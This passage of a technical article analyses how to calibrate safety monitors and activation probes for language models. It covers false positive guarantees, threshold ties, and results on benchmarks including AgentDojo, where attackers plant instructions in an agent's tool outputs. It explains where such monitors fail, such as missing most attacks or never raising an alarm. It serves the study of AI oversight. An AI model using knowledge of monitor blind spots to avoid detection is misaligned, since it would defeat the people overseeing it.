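The 95% is a probability over calibration sets, so about one team in twenty that follows the procedure will still exceed its target FPR. The guarantee also covers only the overall rate, so a monitor can stay within 1% overall while flagging 5% of the harmless requests in one language.

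### Ties at the threshold

The procedure assumes the monitor flags only inputs that score strictly above the threshold. This matters when many inputs share a score. If a judge gives 0.5% of harmless responses a 10 and 3% a 9, a threshold can give an FPR of 0.5% or 3.5%, but not 1%. Gao explains that under the strict rule ties can only lower the true FPR, so the guarantee holds but is conservative. If the monitor also flags scores equal to the threshold, the guarantee can fail. Gao's code originally flagged these ties, but correcting it changed no test decisions because no test score equalled a threshold.

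Coarse scores can also leave a monitor with no useful threshold. If 2% of harmless responses get the highest possible score, a monitor with a 1% false positive target can't flag that score, so it flags nothing.

### Gao's four monitors

Gao applied the ranked-score procedure to four prediction tasks, with 95% confidence and targets of 5% and 10%. The first used the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, a probe predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request. The third used AgentDojo, where an attacker plants instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The fourth used ST-WebAgentBench, where the probe predicted whether an agent working in a browser would fail its task.

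For the agents, Gao counted false alarms per case instead of per attempt. The AgentDojo agent tried each case ten times, and reviewers would have to look at a case if any safe attempt raised an alarm. If each safe attempt had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts were independent, about 40% of cases with ten safe attempts would raise at least one. Gao therefore calibrated on the highest score among each case's safe attempts.

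The table shows results for the main activation probe on each task. The fourth column is r/(m+1), the average FPR to expect if calibration and test cases come from the same distribution.

| Task | Negative calibration cases | Target FPR | Expected FPR | FPR on test | TPR on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 10% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
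| Refusals | 372 | 5% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| Refusals | 372 | 10% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 2.0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 10% | 5.0% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 5% or 10% | no threshold | – | – |

On ST-WebAgentBench, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but 23 calibration cases are too few for either FPR target. Even a threshold set at the highest of the 23 scores supports only an FPR limit of about 12%. Gao's procedure therefore sets an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. This gives an FPR of zero, but Gao rightly does not count it as a success.

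A second AgentDojo probe averages activations over the whole request instead of reading the last token. Its AUROC of 0.92 was the highest of any monitor on that benchmark, but it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Even at the 10% setting, it caught only four.

Part of the explanation is that the AUROC measures how well the scores rank single attempts, while the threshold depends on the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case. Even with one attempt per case, a high AUROC would not rule out such a failure. If two of 100 harmless inputs outscore every harmful one, the AUROC can still be as high as 0.98, but a threshold at the second-highest harmless score would catch none of the harmful inputs.

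The measured rates are imprecise because they come from only 38 cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. A probe that catches none of the 38 could still have a true TPR of up to about 9%. The results also depended heavily on the number of attempts per case. When Gao recalibrated with one attempt per case, only four of the ten random seeds left enough calibration cases for a 5% target. At the 10% target, the TPR of a text-only monitor ranged from 5% to 94% across seeds.

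### Calibration noise or a change of distribution?

On AgentDojo, the 10% setting produced false alarms in 14 of 75 cases for the activation probe, and in 15 each for the text monitor and a monitor that combined the two. An unlucky sample of calibration cases or a difference between calibration and test cases could in principle cause this.

We can tell them apart using the ranked-score theory. Gao's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. If the calibration and test scores came from the same distribution, the true FPR would average 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the probe would raise about four false alarms on 75 test cases. Allowing for the randomness in both the threshold and the test cases, Gao calculated that the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%.

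Calibration noise is therefore a poor explanation, and the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases. Gao drew the two sets from different user tasks, and the benchmark has only four groups of tasks. Errors were also uneven across these groups. At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where its FPR was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

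The refusal probe's FPR of 8.7% was above the expected 7.5%, but the difference is within ordinary noise, since calibration alone gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points. False alarms did not limit this probe much. Although its threshold was well supported, it still missed 28% of refusals at the 5% setting because their scores overlapped with those of other requests. Gao tried moving more of the data into calibration, but that didn't solve the problem.

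Changing the probe's training objective had mixed results. In an exploratory test, Gao trained the refusal probe to rank well only at FPRs up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% with fewer false alarms. Training a version for FPRs up to 5% lowered the TPR at the 5% setting from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### When reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

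A classifier's design can also change how the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap near a strict threshold. *Reasoning’s Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that classify a text directly with the same models writing out their reasoning first. The score is the probability the model gives to the label "unsafe" rather than "safe".

For a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but cut the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. The same trade-off appeared in most of the other models, and in a second task of detecting answers that their source documents don't support.

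The team traced this to how the score changes as the model reasons. One harmless prompt asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The model's probability that the prompt was unsafe started at 9% and ended at 99%, after the model wrote about people who might fall for get-rich-quick schemes. The average probability across all the harmless texts that the models misclassified also rose steadily during the reasoning.

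The TPR at a low FPR drops when harmless texts score as high as the clearest harmful ones. Stretching all scores towards 0 and 1 doesn't cause this by itself, because it keeps their order and so leaves the TPR at any given FPR unchanged unless rounding creates ties. With reasoning, the Llama model flags 15.3% of harmless texts at the default threshold of 0.5. Lowering that rate to 1% requires a threshold above the scores of nearly all these confident errors, and of most harmful texts too.

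With reasoning, the average TPR was 13.8% at an FPR of 1% and 32.2% at 3%, so each extra point of FPR adds about nine points of TPR. If a team set the 1% threshold from 1,000 harmless texts, the calibration formula implies that noise in the threshold would move the TPR by roughly 3 points, about a fifth of its value.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than taking the score from the label's probability. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, stated confidence gave an average TPR at a 1% FPR of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, compared with 30.6% and 16.8% for label probabilities. On several benchmarks, the TPR from stated confidence was zero. The two kinds of score were strongly correlated, and Chegini and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarseness of the stated numbers, which again produces ties.

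Reasoning can help. On a set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B made few false alarms when it reasoned, and its TPR at a 1% FPR rose from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the scores from both modes raised it to 79.2%. Across all six question sets in that task, averaging the scores gave a TPR of 58.0%, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain also helped, but direct classification generally remained better.

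### Thresholds that maximise accuracy

Some teams set no target FPR and instead choose the threshold that gives the best result on labelled data. Kramár and colleagues, for example, minimised a weighted error rate. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, gives the condition for the best threshold when the index has the form A × TPR − B × FPR. Raising the threshold slightly loses A·f1(t) and gains B·f0(t), and these balance where

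f1(t)/f0(t) = B/A

Youden's index, TPR minus FPR, weights the two rates equally, so its ratio is 1. For accuracy, the ratio is the number of harmless inputs per harmful one, which is 99 if 1% of inputs are harmful. With the normal scores used above, maximising Youden's index gives a threshold with an FPR of 8.3% and a TPR of 92%, while maximising accuracy gives one with an FPR of 0.12% and a TPR of 39%. If a team maximises accuracy on balanced data and then deploys the monitor where attacks are rare, its threshold will be very different from the one that maximises accuracy in use.

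Maximised thresholds are also harder to estimate. Mohammadi and van de Geer (2005), in *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization*, sketch the reason. Let d be the distance between a candidate threshold and the best one:

1. Accuracy is flat at its peak, so the true accuracy lost is proportional to d².
2. On n examples, the two thresholds give different verdicts only for inputs that score between them, a share proportional to d. The noise in the measured difference is therefore proportional to √(d/n).
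3. The data can favour the wrong threshold as long as this noise is about as large as the loss. Setting d² equal to √(d/n) gives d = n^(−1/3).

Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, proved the general theorem behind this rate. Halving the threshold's error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a quantile. The limiting distribution is that of the point where a random curve plus a parabola reaches its lowest value, which is not a normal distribution.

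The formula of Mohammadi and van de Geer makes the difference concrete. Take the same normal scores, with half of the examples harmful. The accuracy-maximising threshold has an FPR of 8.3%, and a team could also reach it by setting a quantile on the harmless half:

| Labelled examples | Standard deviation of FPR, threshold maximises accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of FPR, threshold is a quantile (points) | Average accuracy lost by maximising (points) |
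|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 8,000 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Accuracy is hardly affected, because the loss in accuracy shrinks as n^(−2/3). Many thresholds are almost equally accurate, so random variation in the calibration data largely determines which one is chosen. A team that watches only accuracy would consider the monitor stable, even though its false alarms vary from one calibration to the next.

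The cube-root rate applies when the chance of harm rises gradually with the score near the threshold. If the chance of harm instead jumps from below one-half to above one-half at a single score, the error in the estimated threshold shrinks much faster, as 1/n.

### Error bars for a maximised threshold

The bootstrap works for a threshold set at a quantile of the harmless scores if they have a density there, but it fails for a threshold chosen by maximising a metric. In *On the Bootstrap of the Maximum Score Estimator*, Abrevaya and Huang (2005) proved that it fails for a method from economics that chooses the weights of a linear classifier to maximise the share of correct yes-or-no predictions. Their theory extends to other estimators whose error shrinks in proportion to the inverse cube root of the sample size.

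Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2020), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics*, explain why the bootstrap fails here. Near the best threshold, true accuracy follows a smooth parabola. The bootstrap adds the right amount of noise, but it treats the accuracy measured on the original data as the true curve, and that measured curve is jagged at the scale of n^(−1/3).

Their method uses full-sized resamples and corrects the curve. They estimate the parabola's curvature by comparing the accuracy at the chosen threshold with the accuracy a small step to either side. In each resample, they subtract the original jagged curve, add the estimated parabola, and find the new maximum. The step must shrink as data accumulate, but more slowly than n^(−1/3). Subsampling and the m-out-of-n bootstrap also work, with a scaling factor of n^(1/3) instead of √n.

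Another approach is to smooth the quantity being maximised. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced the yes-or-no step with a gradual curve that gets steeper as the sample grows. The estimate then has a normal distribution in large samples and converges faster than the cube-root rate, at the best rate possible under the method's assumptions. Hsieh and Turnbull (1996), in *Nonparametric Methods for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, compared estimates from raw and smoothed distributions for medical cut-offs that maximise Youden's index.

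Smoothing doesn't make the usual formulas reliable in small samples. In *Bootstrap Critical Values for Tests Based on the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator* (1996), Horowitz warned that tests based on the large-sample normal distribution can have error rates far from the stated ones. He showed that the bootstrap, which is valid for the smoothed estimator, gives more accurate critical values.

A team that recalibrates often can avoid the cube-root rate without any of these methods. It can use the index once, on as much labelled data as it can find, to choose a target FPR. Each later calibration then needs only harmless inputs, because the threshold for that FPR is a quantile of their scores.

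## Smoothing the metric, averaging runs and referring borderline inputs

Some inputs will score close to the threshold however carefully a team sets it. The team can count borderline inputs as partial flags, average the decisions of many probes, average the metric over several runs, or refer borderline inputs to a stronger classifier. These remedies remove different parts of the noise. Partial flags and averaged runs change only the reported metric, while referral changes what the monitor does.

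### Counting borderline inputs as partial flags

The soft flag rate replaces the yes-or-no flag with a smooth function of the score. With a Gaussian curve of width h, an input with score x counts as

Φ((x − t)/h)

of a flag, and the soft flag rate is the average of these values. With h = 0.1, an input exactly at the threshold counts as half a flag, and one 0.1 above it counts as 0.84 of a flag. As h shrinks to zero, the soft flag rate becomes the ordinary, or hard, flag rate.

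The value Φ((x − t)/h) is also the probability that x exceeds a threshold drawn from a normal distribution with mean t and standard deviation h. The soft flag rate is therefore the hard flag rate averaged over this distribution of thresholds.

This reading leads to the variance. Suppose that each run adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to an input's underlying score.

1. The square of a soft flag is the probability that the score exceeds two thresholds drawn independently. Its average over runs is the probability that the score exceeds both when the same noise applies to both comparisons.
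2. The square of the average soft flag is the same probability when each comparison has its own noise. The variance is the first probability minus the second.
3. Where the density is flat, adding up this difference over all inputs gives f(t) times a difference between two averages: the average of the larger of two draws when each has its own noise, minus the same average when they share it.
4. The larger of two draws exceeds their midpoint by half the distance between them. Shared noise cancels out of that distance, so half of it averages h/√π. With separate noise, it averages √(h² + σ²)/√π.

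The average variance per input is therefore f(t)(√(h² + σ²) − h)/√π. For the hard flag rate it was f(t)σ/√π, so smoothing multiplies the variance from independent noise by

(√(h² + σ²) − h)/σ

With σ = 0.05 and h = 0.1, this is 0.24, and the standard deviation on 1,000 inputs falls from 0.53 to 0.26 percentage points.

The soft flag rate also varies less when each run uses fresh inputs. Its variance is then about (R(1−R) − f(t)h/√π)/n. With a flag rate of 20%, f(t) = 1 and h = 0.1, the variance falls by 35%, as much as it would from testing 54% more inputs.

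### The bias and the choice of width

Averaging over nearby thresholds introduces a bias if the flag rate curves as the threshold moves. The flag rate's slope is −f(t), so its curvature is −f′(t), where f′ is the slope of the density. Averaging over thresholds with standard deviation h adds half of h² times the curvature:

bias ≈ −½h²f′(t)

The size of the bias is ½h²|f′(t)|. The soft flag rate is too high if the density is falling at the threshold, as it usually is for a monitor that flags few inputs. The middle columns of the table use the main example, with f(t) = 1, σ = 0.05 and 1,000 inputs. The last column uses the earlier example of a 1% flag rate, with a density that falls by a factor of e for every 0.1 of score.

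| Width h | Variance multiplier | Standard deviation (points) | Soft rate when the hard rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.00% |
| 0.025 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 1.03% |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.13% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 1.65% |

A width that works well at a flag rate of 20% can therefore be far too large at 1%. For the soft flag rate to estimate the hard one, the width h should be small compared with the distance over which the density changes. Suppose the density at the threshold, f(t), is 1 and falls by 20% for every 0.1 of score. With 1,000 inputs, the total error from bias and independent noise is lowest at h ≈ 0.04, which reduces it from 0.53 points without smoothing to about 0.40. A width of 0.1 would raise it to about 1.0. With 10,000 inputs there is less noise to remove, so the best width is only about 0.02 and the gain is smaller.

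A team comparing two models can tolerate more bias, because much of it cancels if both models' densities have similar slopes at the threshold. But the team should fix h before seeing the results, because otherwise it could try several widths and report the one that favours its own model. Soft flag rates with different widths also aren't comparable, as the last column shows. The team should publish h with the scale of the scores, because a width of 0.1 means something different before the logistic function than after it.

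### Shared shifts, clusters and gaps

If all scores rise by a small amount δ, the soft flag rate rises by δ times the Gaussian-weighted average density around the threshold. Where the density is flat, that average equals the density at the threshold, f(t), and smoothing does not reduce the shift's effect. With f(t) = 1, a shared shift with standard deviation τ = 0.02 alone gives both the soft and hard flag rates a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. When independent noise is included, smoothing with h = 0.1 reduces the total standard deviation on 1,000 inputs only from 2.07 to 2.02 points.

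Smoothing does help when many inputs fall within a range narrower than h. For the cluster described earlier, with 30% of inputs spread around the threshold with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same shared shift moves the hard flag rate by 8.7 points but the soft one by 2.3. For an atom containing 10% of the inputs, smoothing reduces the flag rate's standard deviation from 5 points to 0.8. This smaller standard deviation also halves when the team quadruples its training data, because the soft flag rate no longer jumps. The estimate becomes steadier because smoothing changes the quantity being estimated, as Laber and Qian's smooth surrogate does, so the result doesn't contradict Hirano and Porter's limit on removing bias.

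When the threshold falls in a gap between scores, the soft flag rate can be noisier than the hard one. For example, if no scores lie within 0.1 of the threshold and the density outside that gap is 1, shifting all scores by 0.02 moves the soft flag rate by 0.6 points but leaves the hard one unchanged.

Smoothing also has almost no effect when a model switches from refusing to complying and its score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. With t = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the smoothed metric counts these scores as almost 0 and 1, and the hard flag rate counts them as exactly 0 and 1.

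### Bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains many probes on resampled versions of the training data and replaces the original probe's decision on an input with the share of these probes that flag it. As in the earlier bootstrap calculation, that share is Φ(d + Z) for an input d standard errors above the threshold, where Z is the original probe's error in the same units.

In the analysis that Bühlmann reuses from his work with Yu, averaging reduces the variance at d = 0 from 1/4 for a single verdict to 1/12, the variance of a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The mean is one-half in both cases, so there is approximately no bias. For an atom of 10% of the inputs at d = 0, the standard deviation of the flag rate would fall from 5 to 2.9 percentage points, but more training data would not reduce it further.

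Away from the threshold, bagging introduces a bias by pulling the decision towards one-half. Mean squared error combines the variance with the square of the bias, measured here from the average verdict of a single probe:

| Distance from the threshold, d (standard errors) | Mean squared error, single probe | Mean squared error, bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
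| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0026 |

Bühlmann finds that bagging has the lower error up to a distance of 2.3 standard errors. Beyond that, bagging has the higher error, though both errors are tiny.

The share Φ(d + Z) is a soft flag whose width is the standard error of the input's score. For evenly spread inputs whose scores move independently, setting h = σ in the earlier formula shows that bagging multiplies the variance by √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Buja and Stuetzle proved more generally in *Smoothing Effects of Bagging* (2018) that a bagged statistic is smooth even if the original is not, and that smaller resamples smooth more. Choosing the resample size is therefore the same kind of problem as choosing h. Bühlmann recommends half the data, drawn without replacement, as a good general choice.

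Using a majority vote to turn the average back into a yes-or-no decision would undo the benefit in Bühlmann's model, because Φ(d + Z) exceeds one-half exactly when d + Z exceeds zero, which is also when the original probe flags the input. Bagging therefore steadies the metric, or a score passed to a later stage, but not the final decision.

Bühlmann's calculation assumes that the probe's errors are normal and that the bootstrap works for its scores. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, first published in 2023, proved a guarantee that needs neither assumption. It covers any training method whose output stays within fixed limits. Suppose a team removes one training example, trains again and checks how far the averaged score of an input moves. If each probe trains on m of the n examples, drawn without replacement, and there are enough probes, the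 share of examples whose removal moves the score by more than ε is at most a constant times

(1/(nε²)) × m/(n − m)

With 1,000 examples, half-sized resamples and ε = 0.1, the expression is 0.1. If the constant were 1, at most 10% of the examples could move the score by more than 0.1. The bound holds for every input, including those unlike the training data. In a simulation with 500 examples and 200 features, removing an example often changed logistic regression's predictions far more than those of its bagged version.

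However, removing one example is a much smaller change than collecting a new training set. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged score, so an input's classification can still change if that score is close to the threshold.

More stable predictions aren't always more accurate. In *Bagging Equalizes Influence*, Grandvalet (2004) studied examples where the usual explanation, that bagging reduces variance, is doubtful at best. He found evidence that bagging evens out the influence of the training examples. This helps if the most influential examples are misleading and hurts if they are informative. A safety probe may depend on a few rare attacks in its training data, and each is missing from about 37% of bootstrap samples. Bagging could then weaken the signal the team most wants to keep.

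Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2024), in *When does Subagging Work?*, found a similar limit for decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no splits. Averaging trees trained on half-samples improved on a single tree with the same number of splits. But a single tree of the best size could beat an average of trees that were too large. A team should therefore compare a bagged probe with a well-tuned single probe, not just with one of the unstable probes it averages.

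### Averaging over runs

If k runs are independent, averaging their flag rates divides the variance from both kinds of noise by k:

variance of the average ≈ (f(t)σ/(n√π) + f(t)²τ²)/k

In the main example, averaging ten runs on 1,000 inputs reduces the standard deviation from 2.07 to 0.65 points. A single run on 10,000 inputs needs the same number of scores but reduces it only to 2.01.

Averaging runs reduces noise only if each run repeats the step that causes it. If a badly placed threshold accounts for most of the shared shift, averaging a hundred runs that use the same calibration set will leave the error almost unchanged.

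How much extra training runs help depends on how the noise between runs compares with sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining a language model with only the random seed changed. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from different starting weights. The standard deviation between seeds exceeded the sampling standard error in five of 14 tests, and all five had more than 3,600 questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.1 points and the sampling error was 2.0. Extra training runs therefore help most when the test set is large.

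The average over training runs estimates the training procedure's average flag rate, but a company deploys only one probe. If ten retrained probes have flag rates with a standard deviation of 2.07 points, the 95% interval for the procedure's average is about ±1.5 points. The interval for the next probe's flag rate is ±4.9 points, and training more probes cannot narrow it much below ±4. To estimate the deployed probe's flag rate, the company has to test that probe on fresh inputs, where the binomial formula applies.

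Another option is to deploy the average of ten probes. If different seeds cause the shared shift, averaging the scores reduces the shift's standard deviation by a factor of √10, and the resulting noise in the flag rate falls from 2 points to 0.6. For linear probes on the same activations, averaging the weights gives a single probe that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. But averaging doesn't reduce a shift that comes from the choice of training examples, because all ten probes were trained on the same ones.

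*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tests a similar idea on models that judge whether an image or request is unsafe. Each run repeats the classification with differently worded instructions. Averaging the scores across wordings gave better-calibrated probabilities than choosing the best single wording, for all three models on both benchmarks. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 22.0 to 12.3 percentage points on one benchmark. But better calibration doesn't guarantee a higher true positive rate (TPR) at a strict threshold, because the two depend on different properties of the scores.

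### Referring borderline inputs to a stronger classifier

A monitor can also refer borderline inputs to a second classifier. In the cascade built by Kramár and colleagues, the probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. It sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, which classifies them. The cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone, at roughly 1/50 of Flash's inference cost. Referring about 8% of prompts also brought the error below that of either the probe or Flash alone.

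This can work partly because the two classifiers make different mistakes. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash, but it missed 26.3% of the attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 13.5% for Flash. Referring more prompts than the best setting raised the error again. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact order of the settings is uncertain.

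McKenzie and colleagues send the inputs with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then average its score with the probe's. One cascade of this kind used a fine-tuned Llama 8B on 40% of inputs and performed as well as using that model on all of them. In their tests, a cascade could typically match a language model with a third to a half of the compute. Half of their test inputs were high-stakes, so the median was a reasonable place to look for uncertain cases. If only 1% of a monitor's inputs were harmful, the median input would usually be plainly harmless, and the monitor should instead refer inputs with scores near the threshold.

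Referral replaces one boundary with two, at the edges of the band. But an input that crosses an edge changes its verdict only if the stronger classifier disagrees with the probe. Let q₁ be the share of inputs at the lower edge that the stronger classifier would flag, and q₂ the share at the upper edge. If all probe scores rise slightly, some inputs enter the band at the bottom, and a share q₁ of them gain a flag. Others leave it at the top, and a share 1 − q₂ of them gain a flag because the stronger classifier would have passed them. If the density is the same at both edges as at the original threshold, the effect of the shift is multiplied by

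q₁ + (1 − q₂) = 1 − (q₂ − q₁)

If the stronger classifier flags 10% of inputs at the lower edge and 90% at the upper edge, the multiplier is 0.2, and a shared shift that would have moved the flag rate by 2 points moves it by 0.4 points. If it flags half at both edges, the multiplier is 1. The monitor then has two boundaries, each with half the effect of the original, so the flag rate is as sensitive to the shift as before. Referral therefore steadies the flag rate only if the stronger classifier largely agrees with the probe at the edges. Widening the band usually makes this more likely, but it requires running the stronger classifier on more inputs.

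If the noise is independent and the band is much wider than σ, the same multiplier applies to the variance. A multiplier of 0.2 then reduces the standard deviation on 1,000 inputs from 0.53 to 0.24 points.

The stronger classifier also adds noise. Suppose the band contains 200 of the 1,000 inputs and its verdicts on 5% of them flip between runs. If the flips are independent, they add a standard deviation of about 0.22 points, bringing the total to 0.33. A change that affects all referred inputs could have a larger effect. If a new version of the language model flags an extra 5% of them, the overall flag rate rises by one point.

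### Does a soft rate measure anything real?

One objection to the soft flag rate is that no user experiences what it measures. It can count a request as 0.4 of a flag, but a deployed monitor either flags a request or lets it through. The objection is correct about operating costs. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 1% of its traffic but has a soft rate of 1.65%, so a company that planned its reviews from the soft rate would hire 65% too many reviewers.

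A threshold can also remove noise that doesn't matter. Fewer prompts flipped when Larsen grouped three response labels into two, because some flips were between labels that lead to the same action. A metric that responds to every change in the score would include this noise.

Some thresholded metrics depend little on the exact threshold. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates a detector of false statements using two cut-offs, one for the true labels and one for the detector's scores. Moving either cut-off from 0.5 to 0.45 or 0.55 changed the headline score by at most 1.66 points on four benchmarks and 3.37 on a fifth, so smoothing would probably add little there.

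Soft flag rates are more useful for comparing models or tracking a monitor over time. Suppose 10% of inputs move from a score of 0.2 to 0.45 after a model update. At a threshold of 0.5, the hard flag rate stays the same. The soft rate with h = 0.1 rises by 3.1 points, so the team can see that a further small shift could produce many new flags. It is therefore sensible to use soft rates to detect changes, and hard rates with suitable intervals to estimate reviews, refusals and missed attacks.

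### Continuous metrics in language-model evaluation

Researchers who compare language models face the same choice. They can mark each answer right or wrong, or use a continuous metric, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) link the noise in right-or-wrong scores to narrow margins. They tested a small language model trained with eight seeds, at ten checkpoints (saved stages of training) per seed. For questions the model got right, they measured the margin as the difference in log-probability per character between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The median margin was 0.003 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and 0.404 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. After adjusting for the share of correct answers, the noise between seeds was 0.62 on HellaSwag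 and 0.20 on MMLU.

Within MMLU, questions with narrower margins were also noisier (correlation −0.57). Within HellaSwag the correlation was only −0.08, perhaps because almost all its margins are narrow. Its designers chose wrong answers that are hard to tell from the right one, which in effect places many questions near the boundary.

Madaan and colleagues compared the two kinds of metric by signal-to-noise ratio, which they calculated by dividing each metric's average by its standard deviation across their ten training seeds. Switching to the continuous metric raised the ratio on all ten tests they compared, including from 46 to 382 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, from 52 to 348 on MMLU, and from 7.9 to 15.2 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

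These ratios exaggerate how useful a continuous metric is for comparing models. The models scored 25.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a ratio of 348 shows that the metric was very steady even though the models knew almost nothing the test covers. Adding a constant to every score would also raise the ratio without making it easier to tell two models apart. On GSM8K, the continuous metric followed training progress less consistently than accuracy did (rank correlation of 0.30 versus 0.74).

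Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used a better definition. Their signal is the largest difference between any two models, and their noise is the standard deviation over a model's final checkpoints, both divided by the average score. The continuous metric, bits per byte, measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. They also measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of training datasets that small and large models rank in the same order. The table compares bits per byte with each benchmark's usual metric:

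| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual metric | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

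Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of benchmarks. It also lowered the error in predicting a larger model's score on 73.3% of them, but on SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. In a related test that already used bits per byte, averaging over checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

This is good evidence that continuous metrics give steadier rankings, particularly for small models that rarely solve a task. But decision accuracy compares each metric with itself at a larger scale, so a steady ranking in bits per byte doesn't guarantee the same ranking in solved problems. For monitors, a team can measure soft and hard flag rates on a large test set and check whether they rank the models in the same order.

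### Two models whose flag rates differ by 2 points

Suppose a monitor flags 20% of one model's responses and 22% of another's, on the same 1,000 prompts. The difference of 2 points could have several causes. With a threshold of 0.5 and h = 0.1, the soft flag rate helps distinguish them:

| How the second model's scores differ | Hard difference (points) | Soft difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of responses score 0.51 instead of 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
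| 2% of responses score 0.9 instead of 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All responses score 0.02 higher, with a flat density of 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the first row, the models behave almost identically, and a slightly different threshold would remove the gap, but at the current threshold users of the second model would see 20 more flags per 1,000 responses. The other two rows look the same in both metrics, so the team would have to inspect the scores to tell a few large changes from many small ones.

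Whether the gap is larger than the noise depends on the kind of noise. With independent noise of σ = 0.05, the difference between two hard flag rates has a standard deviation of 0.75 points, so a 2-point gap is 2.7 standard deviations. The difference between two soft flag rates has a standard deviation of 0.37 points, so a 2-point gap is 5.5 standard deviations.

If each model needs its own probe, and retraining shifts all of a model's scores together, independently of the other model's, with τ = 0.02, the difference in flag rates has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The gap is then only 0.7 standard deviations in either metric. To reduce the standard deviation to 1 point, the team would have to train about nine probes per model and average their results. If the team uses the same probe and threshold for both models, a shift affects both flag rates and largely cancels in the difference.

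To generalise to other prompts, the team also needs an interval that accounts for the choice of prompts. With separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the difference between the models would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Using the same prompts for both models can reduce this, since only prompts with different verdicts affect the difference. If the monitor flags only the second model's response on 30 prompts and only the first model's on 10, the net difference of 20 is about three times the standard deviation expected from chance, which is √40, or 6.3. If the counts are 110 and 90, the net difference is still 20, but the standard deviation rises to √200, so the difference is only 1.4 times as large.
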